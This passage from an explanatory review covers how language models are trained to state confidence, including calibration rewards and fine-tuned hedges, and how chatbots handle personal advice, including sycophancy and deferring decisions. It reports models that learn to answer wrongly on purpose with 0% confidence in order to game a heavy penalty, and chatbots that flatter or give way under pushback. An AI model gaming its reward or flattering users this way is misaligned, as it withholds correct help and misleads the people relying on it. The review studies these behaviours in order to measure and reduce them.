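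To find the intrinsic confidence, the researchers put the same question to the model again, 20 times in their experiments, and count how many of the new answers contradict the original claim:

$$\text{conf} = 1 - \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{all new answers}}$$

They then rate how decisive the original wording was. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone, so "it's two years" rates close to 1 and "I think it's two years, but I'm not sure" rates well below that. (How real readers interpret such words is a separate matter.) A second language model does the rating. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses a similar set-up, reports a correlation of 0.88 between the rating model and human raters on short answers. For a reply containing several claims, the faithfulness score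 is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \text{average of } \left| \text{decisiveness} - \text{conf} \right|$$

Suppose the chatbot tells the student that the university holds places for two years. Asked 20 more times, it says two years in 12 answers and one year in eight, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. If its first answer was "it's two years" and readers take that as certain, the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness score is 0.6. If it was "I think it's two years, but I'm not sure" and readers take that as about 60%, the score is 1. The university's limit is one year, so the chatbot is wrong either way, but the hedge gives her a reason to email the registry.

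Now suppose all 20 new answers are "two years." The flat statement is then perfectly faithful but still false, and its wording gives her no reason to check it. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can remove them. A faithful model is calibrated only if it is right about as often as it is consistent.

The plain average can give a high score to a model that never adjusts its wording. A model that states everything without hedging, and whose intrinsic confidence averages 0.8, would score 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore also report a version that gives equal weight to every level of intrinsic confidence, on which such a model scores only 0.5. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) found that the confidence behind a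 phrase such as "I think" varies from one kind of task to another. Any average can also hide a badly worded claim, even if that claim matters most. If nine claims in a reply are worded to match the model's confidence exactly and the tenth is a coin-flip guess stated as certain, the reply still scores 0.95.

The 2024 experiments used factual questions with a single correct answer, and the measure is harder to apply to advice. All 20 new answers start from the same message. If the student's account of her tutor is one-sided, the chatbot may take her side every time, and its sycophancy will look like high confidence. It may also assume in all 20 answers that she has no grant to repay.

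When a model makes forecasts, the consistency of its answers can be a poor measure of the odds. A model that puts her chance of keeping the job at 60% may answer "yes, you'll keep it" every time because yes is the likelier answer. An evaluator would do better to ask for the probability and check whether it stays near 60%, although a stable estimate can also be wrong.

The measure may do harm when it is applied to value judgements. If 19 out of 20 of the model's answers are "you should leave", its intrinsic confidence is 0.95, and "I'm 95% sure you should leave" would be a faithful report. The student would probably read that figure as the chance that leaving is right for her, but it measures only how consistently the model gives the same answer.

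### When to ask and when to admit that nobody knows

Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing would reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down in conversation. A chatbot that has to answer the student's first message at once can't find out about the grant she hasn't mentioned, but it could do so in seconds if it were able to reply with a question. They want a chatbot to ask when a request leaves out something important, look up what it doesn't know, and then explain why it is still uncertain about the rest.

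A good question raises the resolution of a forecast. Suppose 100 students send the same message, and 70 of them could leave university without falling into debt within a year. A chatbot that tells each of them 70% is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose it then asks about grants. Of the 20 students who would have to repay one, only four would avoid debt, compared with 66 of the other 80. The chatbot can then tell the first 20 students 20% and the rest about 83%. This lowers its Brier score to about 0.15, which it could not have done by rewording the 70%.

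To ask for clarification at the right moment, a model has to recognise why it is uncertain. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models give separate numerical ratings for their confidence in the next action and for how incomplete the user's request seemed. When the incompleteness rating passed a threshold, the system asked the user for details. Matsnev tested this on five models with simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which left out necessary information. On the household tasks, the models' average score for asking at the right times was 73% higher than with a prompt for a single confidence figure. A model's score falls if it misses a gap or asks needlessly. The result supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but a model can notice a missing shirt size much more easily than a grant that a student never thought to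 mention.

The chatbot should ask a question only when a plausible answer would change its advice. That means asking about the grant and her savings, but probably not about why she chose the subject three years ago.

But more questions won't make her future predictable. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of school grades were so poor. A survey could have recorded some of the causes. One girl did better than predicted partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small. Other causes came later. Another girl's father died unexpectedly after the last survey used for the predictions, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. No questionnaire given when she was nine could have included that. Nor did Lundberg and colleagues find a short list of extra questions that would have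 made the predictions much better.

The student's decision involves the same mixture. She can tell the chatbot about her grant, and the registry can tell her how long it will hold her place, but nobody knows whether the company will lose its biggest customer next spring. Once only that kind of doubt remains, the chatbot should stop asking questions, give her rough odds if it has a base rate, and say plainly that nobody knows more than that. It can then help her prepare for the bad outcome, for example by suggesting that she get a year's leave in writing before she accepts the job.

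## How models are trained and prompted to state their confidence

When a chatbot tells the student "I'm 80% sure", it usually produces the figure as it does the rest of its reply, by generating text that is likely to come next. This process doesn't guarantee that the figure matches how often the model is right. Developers have four main ways to improve the match. They can prompt the model to state its confidence, sample many answers and see whether they agree, fine-tune the model on suitably hedged examples, or reward accurate confidence during reinforcement learning.

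### Asking for a number or a hedge

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to give its confidence as a percentage, or to hedge when it is unsure. This doesn't require training the model, and a student could do it herself.

When models are asked to state their confidence as a percentage, they mostly give high figures. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three small open models answer each mathematics problem ten times and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at high values for wrong answers much as it did for right ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prompted another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for its confidence on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.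 It was right 40% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.53, the same error it would have had if it had stated 93% confidence in every answer.

Verbal hedges do little better. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tested three open models on PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions such as who directed a particular film. They scored faithfulness using the version of the measure that weights all levels of intrinsic confidence equally. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's consistency perfectly, 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and 0 means the model sounds surest where it is least consistent. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

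Stronger models do somewhat better with more elaborate instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models a prompt designed to make them reflect on their own uncertainty. Averaged over ten sets of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61 on a refined version of the same scale. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. These scores are favourable because of the prompt, so the same models may well be less faithful in an ordinary chat.

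With some models, a student can learn something from whether the chatbot hedged at all, but not much from whether it wrote "probably" or "I think". Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by the intrinsic confidence behind them and checked whether the ranking held across tasks. The rankings often seemed consistent, mainly because they counted the absence of a hedge as a type of hedge. When they left out unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

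### Sampling many answers

Instead of asking for confidence, a developer can put the same question to the model many times, as researchers do to measure intrinsic confidence. In one version of this method, software groups the answers by meaning, so that "two years" and "24 months" count as the same. It then measures how spread out the groups are. A common measure is semantic entropy:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{m} P_m \ln P_m$$

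Here $P_m$ is the share of answers with meaning $m$. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) convert the entropy into a confidence, $e^{-\text{SE}}$. If all the answers agree, the entropy is 0 and the confidence is 1. If they split evenly between four meanings, the confidence is 0.25. If a chatbot says in 12 of 20 answers that the university holds places for two years, and in the other eight that it holds them for one, the entropy is about 0.67 and the confidence is about 0.51.

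Yu and colleagues applied this sampling method to three ordinary open models on four sets of factual questions and found average calibration errors between 0.17 and 0.26. That is a fair result for a method that doesn't change the model. But the provider has to generate many replies to show one, and it needs a second program to judge which replies mean the same thing. This is easy when the replies give a deadline, but harder when two replies both advise the student to leave, one because of the money and the other because of her tutor. Like any measure of consistency, sampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

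### Fine-tuning the hedges

A developer can do the sampling once, before release, and teach the model to hedge accordingly in a single reply. Eikema and colleagues call their version Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
2. For each answer, work out the share of the other answers that do not contradict it.
3. Look that share up in a table of hedges, which Eikema and colleagues drew from research on how people interpret such words. A share above 0.9 becomes "certain", 0.55 to 0.7 becomes "likely", 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", and 0.2 to 0.3 becomes "unlikely".
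4. Rewrite the answer with the hedge in it.
5. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

If a chatbot answered "two years" 60% of the time, it would learn to write, "Your university will likely hold your place for two years."

On PopQA, the tuned models scored between 0.71 and 0.79 for faithfulness. The 13-billion-parameter model did almost as well on two other sets of trivia that it had not trained on, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Putting the hedge within the answer worked better than adding it as a separate sentence at the end. On a single high-end processor, preparing the training data for both styles of hedge took about 15 hours, and tuning each model took two and a half hours. Tuning lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

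The method matches the model's wording to how consistent its answers are, without changing what it knows. The resulting answers can sound odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one tuned model named a man and said he was unlikely to be the director. A person that unsure would say "I don't know", which a student would probably find more useful.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

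In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the score, called the reward, is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly, a guess earns an average reward of 0.3 and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence gets the same reward as one given with 10%, so training does nothing to correct a model that already states high confidence.

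One way to discourage a model from guessing is to penalize wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz devised by Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is right 75% of the time then earns an average of $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$, the same as for declining, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. This teaches a model when to decline, but not to tell a student how sure it is when it does answer.

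### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and subtract the squared gap between that confidence and the result. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The table shows the model's reward when its answer has a 30% chance of being right.

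| Reward and stated confidence | If right | If wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, any confidence | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| RLCR, says 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| RLCR, says 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The averages in the last two rows come from $0.3 \times 0.51 - 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.09$ and $0.3 \times 0.99 - 0.7 \times 0.81 = -0.27$. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the usual reward, but under RLCR, overstating it in this example lowers the average reward by 0.36.

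The same holds for any probability. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results and conclude that, in theory, the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

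RLCR's reward equals the model's average score on the quiz with penalties when the threshold $t$ is random and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$. For this to hold, the threshold must have density $2(1-t)$, which makes low thresholds more common than high ones. Tan and colleagues prove a general form of this equivalence. It gives the squared penalty a practical meaning, since a model that overstates its confidence will answer questions it should have declined.

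### When the penalty is too heavy

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the penalty is twice as large, an honest model earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is less than one half. At 30%, it would lose 0.12 on average. It could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

Tan and colleagues found that models do learn this trick. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on factual questions with some of the supporting text removed. On the hardest questions, its accuracy was 21% under the ordinary reward and 10% with the doubled penalty, a loss of more than half its right answers. On the easiest questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53%, a loss of only about a sixth, which suggests that the model was failing questions selectively. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of difficult mathematics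 problems, and on every set when Tan and colleagues rewarded calibration alone. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

With the single penalty, the model answered the factual questions about as accurately as it did with the ordinary reward. A developer can easily produce excellent calibration figures for an advice model by making it useless, so anyone judging those figures should also check its accuracy.

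### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

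| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as expected of a model that claims near-certainty about everything. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. Its Brier score on those questions was 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.235, so the model's confidence contained only a little information about which answers were right.

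In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On other subjects the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the ordinary reward.

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from its reward rather than from the prompt. When the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was told to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis, which also made its replies less than half as long.

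Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, using a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's. On factual questions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Lee and Lee reran RLCR on several models after training them on mathematics. On other subjects, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.48 with the ordinary reward and 0.22 with RLCR. Their own method, RL-ARC, reduced it to 0.17 by having the model also state how sure it is of its reasoning and penalising high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. But RLCR hurt accuracy more than the theory suggests. A model based on Llama scored 59.5% on mathematics with the ordinary reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7%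 with RL-ARC.

In the experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Lee and Lee, models trained with RLCR still had calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.28 on subjects they had not trained on. An adviser who says 80% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.2. Damani and colleagues found much smaller errors on the kind of question the model had trained on, but Lee and Lee found this difference in only one of their three models. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar subjects the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so that their probabilities added up to more than one.

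### Low figures that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does, so if a model almost never states a confidence of 30%, training can rarely reward that figure when it is right. Wang and colleagues prove that the less often a model uses a figure, the weaker the pressure to change that frequency. A model that starts out stating 90% or 95% confidence on every question may therefore learn to shift between a few high figures without learning to tell hard questions from easy ones.

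After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

To solve this, they fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right in 15 of the 50 attempts, each right answer has a target of 65% and each wrong answer a target of 15%, so the average across all 50 is 30%, the same as the success rate. They then select equal numbers of examples for every target, so that low figures appear in training as often as high ones. They train the model's stated confidence on both right and wrong answers, but its reasoning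 only on the right ones.

Adding this step before RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other reward schemes and found an improvement each time. They also found that exact percentages worked better than coarse labels. On mathematics, a model limited to the labels "low", "medium" and "high" had an error of 0.159 even with the extra step.

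### Confidence from other channels

A percentage that the model writes as text can also vary by chance. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with RLCR often gave different figures for the same answer when they sampled it repeatedly. A student might see 60% or 85% for the same claim.

One alternative is to read the confidence from inside the model. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two symbols in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered, the software looks at how probable each symbol is as the next piece of text and calculates

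$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

The result does not depend on a random draw, and it can take any value between 0 and 1. Developers can also train it directly towards the right value, whereas they can only reward a written figure after the model produces it.

This method produces a much finer confidence scale. On mathematics, Fan and colleagues could set 372 cut-offs for deciding which answers to trust, compared with 15 for a model trained with RLCR. When they kept the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% were right, compared with 91.0% for RLCR. On programming tasks, their method beat RLCR by a similar margin but did not differ significantly from the best competing method. Users see the confidence figure only if the app displays it, so a provider would still have to decide how to present it.

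Yu and colleagues instead base the reward on the meaning of the answers. During training, the model answers each question eight times. A right answer earns more if the other answers agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't. The model learns to answer consistently when it is right and to give varied answers when it is wrong, which makes semantic entropy a better guide to its accuracy. The average calibration error fell from 0.259 to 0.111 for the Qwen model, from 0.173 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral.

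RLCR's written confidence figures had errors between 0.163 and 0.199 in the same tests. But Rewarding Doubt, another method that trains written confidence, came close to the new method on two of the three models, with errors of 0.122 and 0.133, although one of those models lost a good deal of accuracy. The case for abandoning written confidence is therefore weaker than the comparison with RLCR suggests. The provider also still has to generate several replies to every question to measure agreement.

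Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" during its reasoning whenever a step looked unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since the untrained model had often failed to finish with an answer in the required form.

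The marker is useful because software can act on it before the model commits to an answer. Guo and colleagues combined it with a small detector that reads the model's internal state, and used both to decide when to look up more information. In a development test, this triggered a search for 88% of the questions the model would have got wrong, compared with 15% before training.

### Reinforcement learning for faithful hedges

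Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence faithfully. The model attaches a confidence figure to every sentence and is rewarded mainly when the figures match how consistently it makes each claim. It also predicts how closely they will match, and training gives extra weight to its more faithful replies if this prediction was accurate. In a second stage, another language model turns the figures into ordinary hedges suited to the reader and the task.

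Training on 2,000 PopQA questions raised the faithfulness score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.60 to 0.84, and that of a Qwen model of the same size from 0.54 to 0.83. The scores barely changed when the second model put the figures into words. Without the extra weight for accurate predictions, Llama reached 0.77, while Qwen fell to 0.51. Human raters strongly preferred these hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which tend to repeat the same few phrases.

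Both small models were therefore more faithful than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70, but they were much less accurate. The trained Qwen model answered 57% of the questions correctly and the Llama model 41%, compared with 78% for Gemini. A student choosing between them would have to decide whether clearer wording about uncertainty matters more than getting more correct answers.

### Training without an answer key

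Almost all of these methods start from questions such as who directed a film, what a sum comes to or whether a program runs. Tan and colleagues assume that the model gives one answer and that it is either completely right or completely wrong, and they list this restriction among the limits of their work. Fan and colleagues name open-ended tasks as a next step.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to advice by extending RLCR to questions with several acceptable answers and training a model to give a separate confidence for each one. In one test, the model proposed three possible diagnoses from a short description of a patient. It found more of the correct diagnoses than a model trained to give a single answer and sampled three times, and it used fewer than half as many words and symbols. But its first choice was right only 43% of the time, compared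 with 55% for the single-answer model. A similar format would suit the student, who has at least three options: take the job, stay, or ask for a year's leave. However, the medical dataset lists the acceptable diagnoses for every patient, and nobody has a list of acceptable answers for her.

Developers could train a model on forecasts about people's lives if they were willing to wait for the outcomes. For example, they could record thousands of predictions about whether a summer hire will still be in the job after eighteen months, check the results, and apply the RLCR reward. That would improve the model's probability estimates of whether jobs last, but not its judgement of whether leaving was the better choice.

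Developers might train a model's confidence in the recommendation itself using judgments from human raters or a second model. The model's confidence would then estimate how likely the rater is to approve of the advice. If raters prefer advice that agrees with the person asking, the model would learn to be more confident when it agrees with that person.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needs only a set of questions and the model's own answers, so a developer could apply it to career questions immediately. But if a student disagreed with her tutor and the model agreed with the student in all ten sampled answers, the procedure would label that view "certain" and train the model to state it as certain.

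The experiments give only limited support for the hope that a model trained on quizzes will also be well calibrated when it gives advice. Calibration improved on unfamiliar subjects, but those subjects were other quizzes and problem sets, and the remaining calibration errors were still often around 0.2. A more relevant test would use messages from several thousand former students who faced a similar choice, along with records of what they did and how it turned out. Researchers could score the model's forecasts against those records and check separately whether it avoided putting a percentage on "you should leave".

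## How models respond to requests for guidance, in test sets and real conversations

The calibration results so far come almost entirely from quizzes and problem sets. Researchers study how chatbots respond to questions like the student's by writing realistic test messages and grading the replies, or by analysing real conversations.

### What people ask Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a random sample of a million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. "Should I take this job?" would count, but a general question about the job market would not. About 38,000 conversations (6%) qualified.

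Health and wellness made up 27% of these and careers 26%, or roughly 10,000 conversations each. Relationships made up 12% and personal finance 11%. Education had no separate category, so the student's question would probably have counted under careers or personal development. Some requests were for higher-risk advice, such as on medication doses, infant care and immigration, and some people said they were asking Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

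Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40% of Claude conversations in December 2025 involved software development. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, and they may well ask for a different mix of advice.

### How often Claude agrees too readily

Anthropic had a model grade the guidance conversations for sycophancy. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

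Relationship conversations therefore account for about a third of all sycophantic conversations, and the sycophancy rate across the other domains averages about 7%. The rate may be higher for messages like the student's, because her question about a job includes a one-sided complaint about her tutor. In relationship conversations, Claude often responded to such complaints by agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account.

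Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks Claude gives way because its training makes it helpful and empathetic, and because it gets only one side of the story. Some of the difference may come from the grading, though. One criterion was whether Claude held its position when challenged, so conversations with pushback had an extra way to be graded sycophantic. Either way, the student has reason to be wary if a chatbot changes its advice after she objects without telling it anything new.

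Anthropic used these findings to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified typical forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships that included them. The model wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's constitution.

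To test the result, the researchers used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave each new model the first part of each conversation as though it had written Claude's replies, then graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved on guidance overall.

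Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things change between models. The test may also favour the new models, because an older model was known to have failed in each of the conversations chosen. The test was deliberately difficult, so it does not measure how often the new models flatter people in ordinary use.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on interpersonal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. This makes a 9% rate of flattery more worrying than it would be if people flattered each other just as often. In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, advice from a measurably sycophantic model still made people's answers more accurate on average.

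Developers can also overcorrect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. If the student has a sound plan and a good offer, a reply like that could harm her as much as flattery would.

### Whether models leave the decision with the user

A chatbot can be frank with a user and still make the user's decision for them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future deliberately. For each behaviour, they had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and kept a varied set of 500. Another model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

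| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
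| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The average for clarifying questions combines two very different groups of models. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while the newest in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. The higher scores are encouraging because a chatbot that asks about money could discover that the student's grant is repayable. But the habit can be fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on the standard messages, and almost any addition to them, such as a word limit, lowered its score.

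The test of deferring important decisions comes closest to the student's question. Each imaginary user faces a decision, such as whether to quit a job, and tells the model that they will act on its answer. In early trials the models consistently declined to decide, so Sturgeon and colleagues added a reason why the model should, such as the user's stress. With this change, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Scores also varied widely within companies, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5%. The models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

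It is debatable whether that is a bad reply. The scoring is based on the assumption that nobody should rely on a chatbot for a major decision after one short exchange. A chatbot that recommended a year's leave, said how sure it was and left the choice to the student might well lose marks, and an evasive reply could score higher. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

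A model that supports agency in one way may undermine it in another. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst average for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. They were more likely than other companies' models to steer users away from unusual values and towards conventional benefits. The unusual values make the test rather artificial, but the same tendency could affect a student who cares more about staying near her grandmother than about her salary.

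Users also cannot assume that a behaviour will last from one version to the next. Three Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% for maintaining social boundaries, whereas the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

The grading was reasonably consistent. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, o3 agreed with their average score better than individual people agreed with the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues also regraded 20 of the models' replies with three other AI judges, and the rankings hardly changed. The main weakness is that a model wrote all the messages, in English. Each test also ends after a single reply, so it can't measure whether a chatbot that defers at first would still do so when the user insists.

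### Advice that experienced raters prefer

None of these tests measures whether the advice is good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice on everyday wellbeing with highly rated Reddit comments. They chose 50 posts from a forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, after excluding crises and other sensitive material. For each post, they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

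Across this study and a follow-up, 210 people rated the advice without being told where it came from. They had experience in jobs such as teaching, human resources, fitness coaching and counselling, although Kumar and colleagues concede that they may not strictly be experts. The raters ranked both models' advice above the top-voted human comments, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They often recognised the AI replies but still preferred them. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

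In the follow-up, Kumar and colleagues tried to improve human and AI advice by having a model revise it, sometimes with guidance from an expert. A simple AI revision made human comments competitive with AI-written ones. Expert guidance did not consistently make the advice more popular, but it reduced sycophancy.

These are good results for AI advice, and they show what the student might lose if a warning persuaded her to ignore it altogether. But the raters judged only how helpful the advice looked, and nobody followed it to see whether their self-discipline improved. The forum posts were also old enough that some may have been in the models' training data.

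Kumar and colleagues also surveyed 148 undergraduates about the kind of AI adviser they would want. Many would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like character or an ordinary commercial chatbot than with a structured, coach-like one. Students may therefore avoid an adviser that keeps asking them to reflect, even if its advice is better.

### The same answer for different people

Kumar's raters knew only what each person chose to write in a post. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a judge knows more about the person who will act on the advice.

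GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and personal finance questions created from Reddit posts. There were six questions on each of eight themes, such as managing debt or buying a home, and none contained personal details.

For each theme, people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile listed 14 facts, including income and debt. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

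The judge was again o3. It scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It scored the same answers twice, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in view.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
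| Low | About 5, "safe" | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | About 5 | About 4 for health, little change for finance |
| High | About 5 | About 3, "somewhat unsafe" |

The two-point drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared with all three models and in both domains. Under an evaluation based on an average user, the same advice would have passed for everyone.

Real users often mention their circumstances, so in a second experiment Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question and collected new answers. In one version, they chose the facts using professionals' rankings of how much each one mattered for safe advice. In the other, they used regular chatbot users' rankings of how likely they would be to mention each one.

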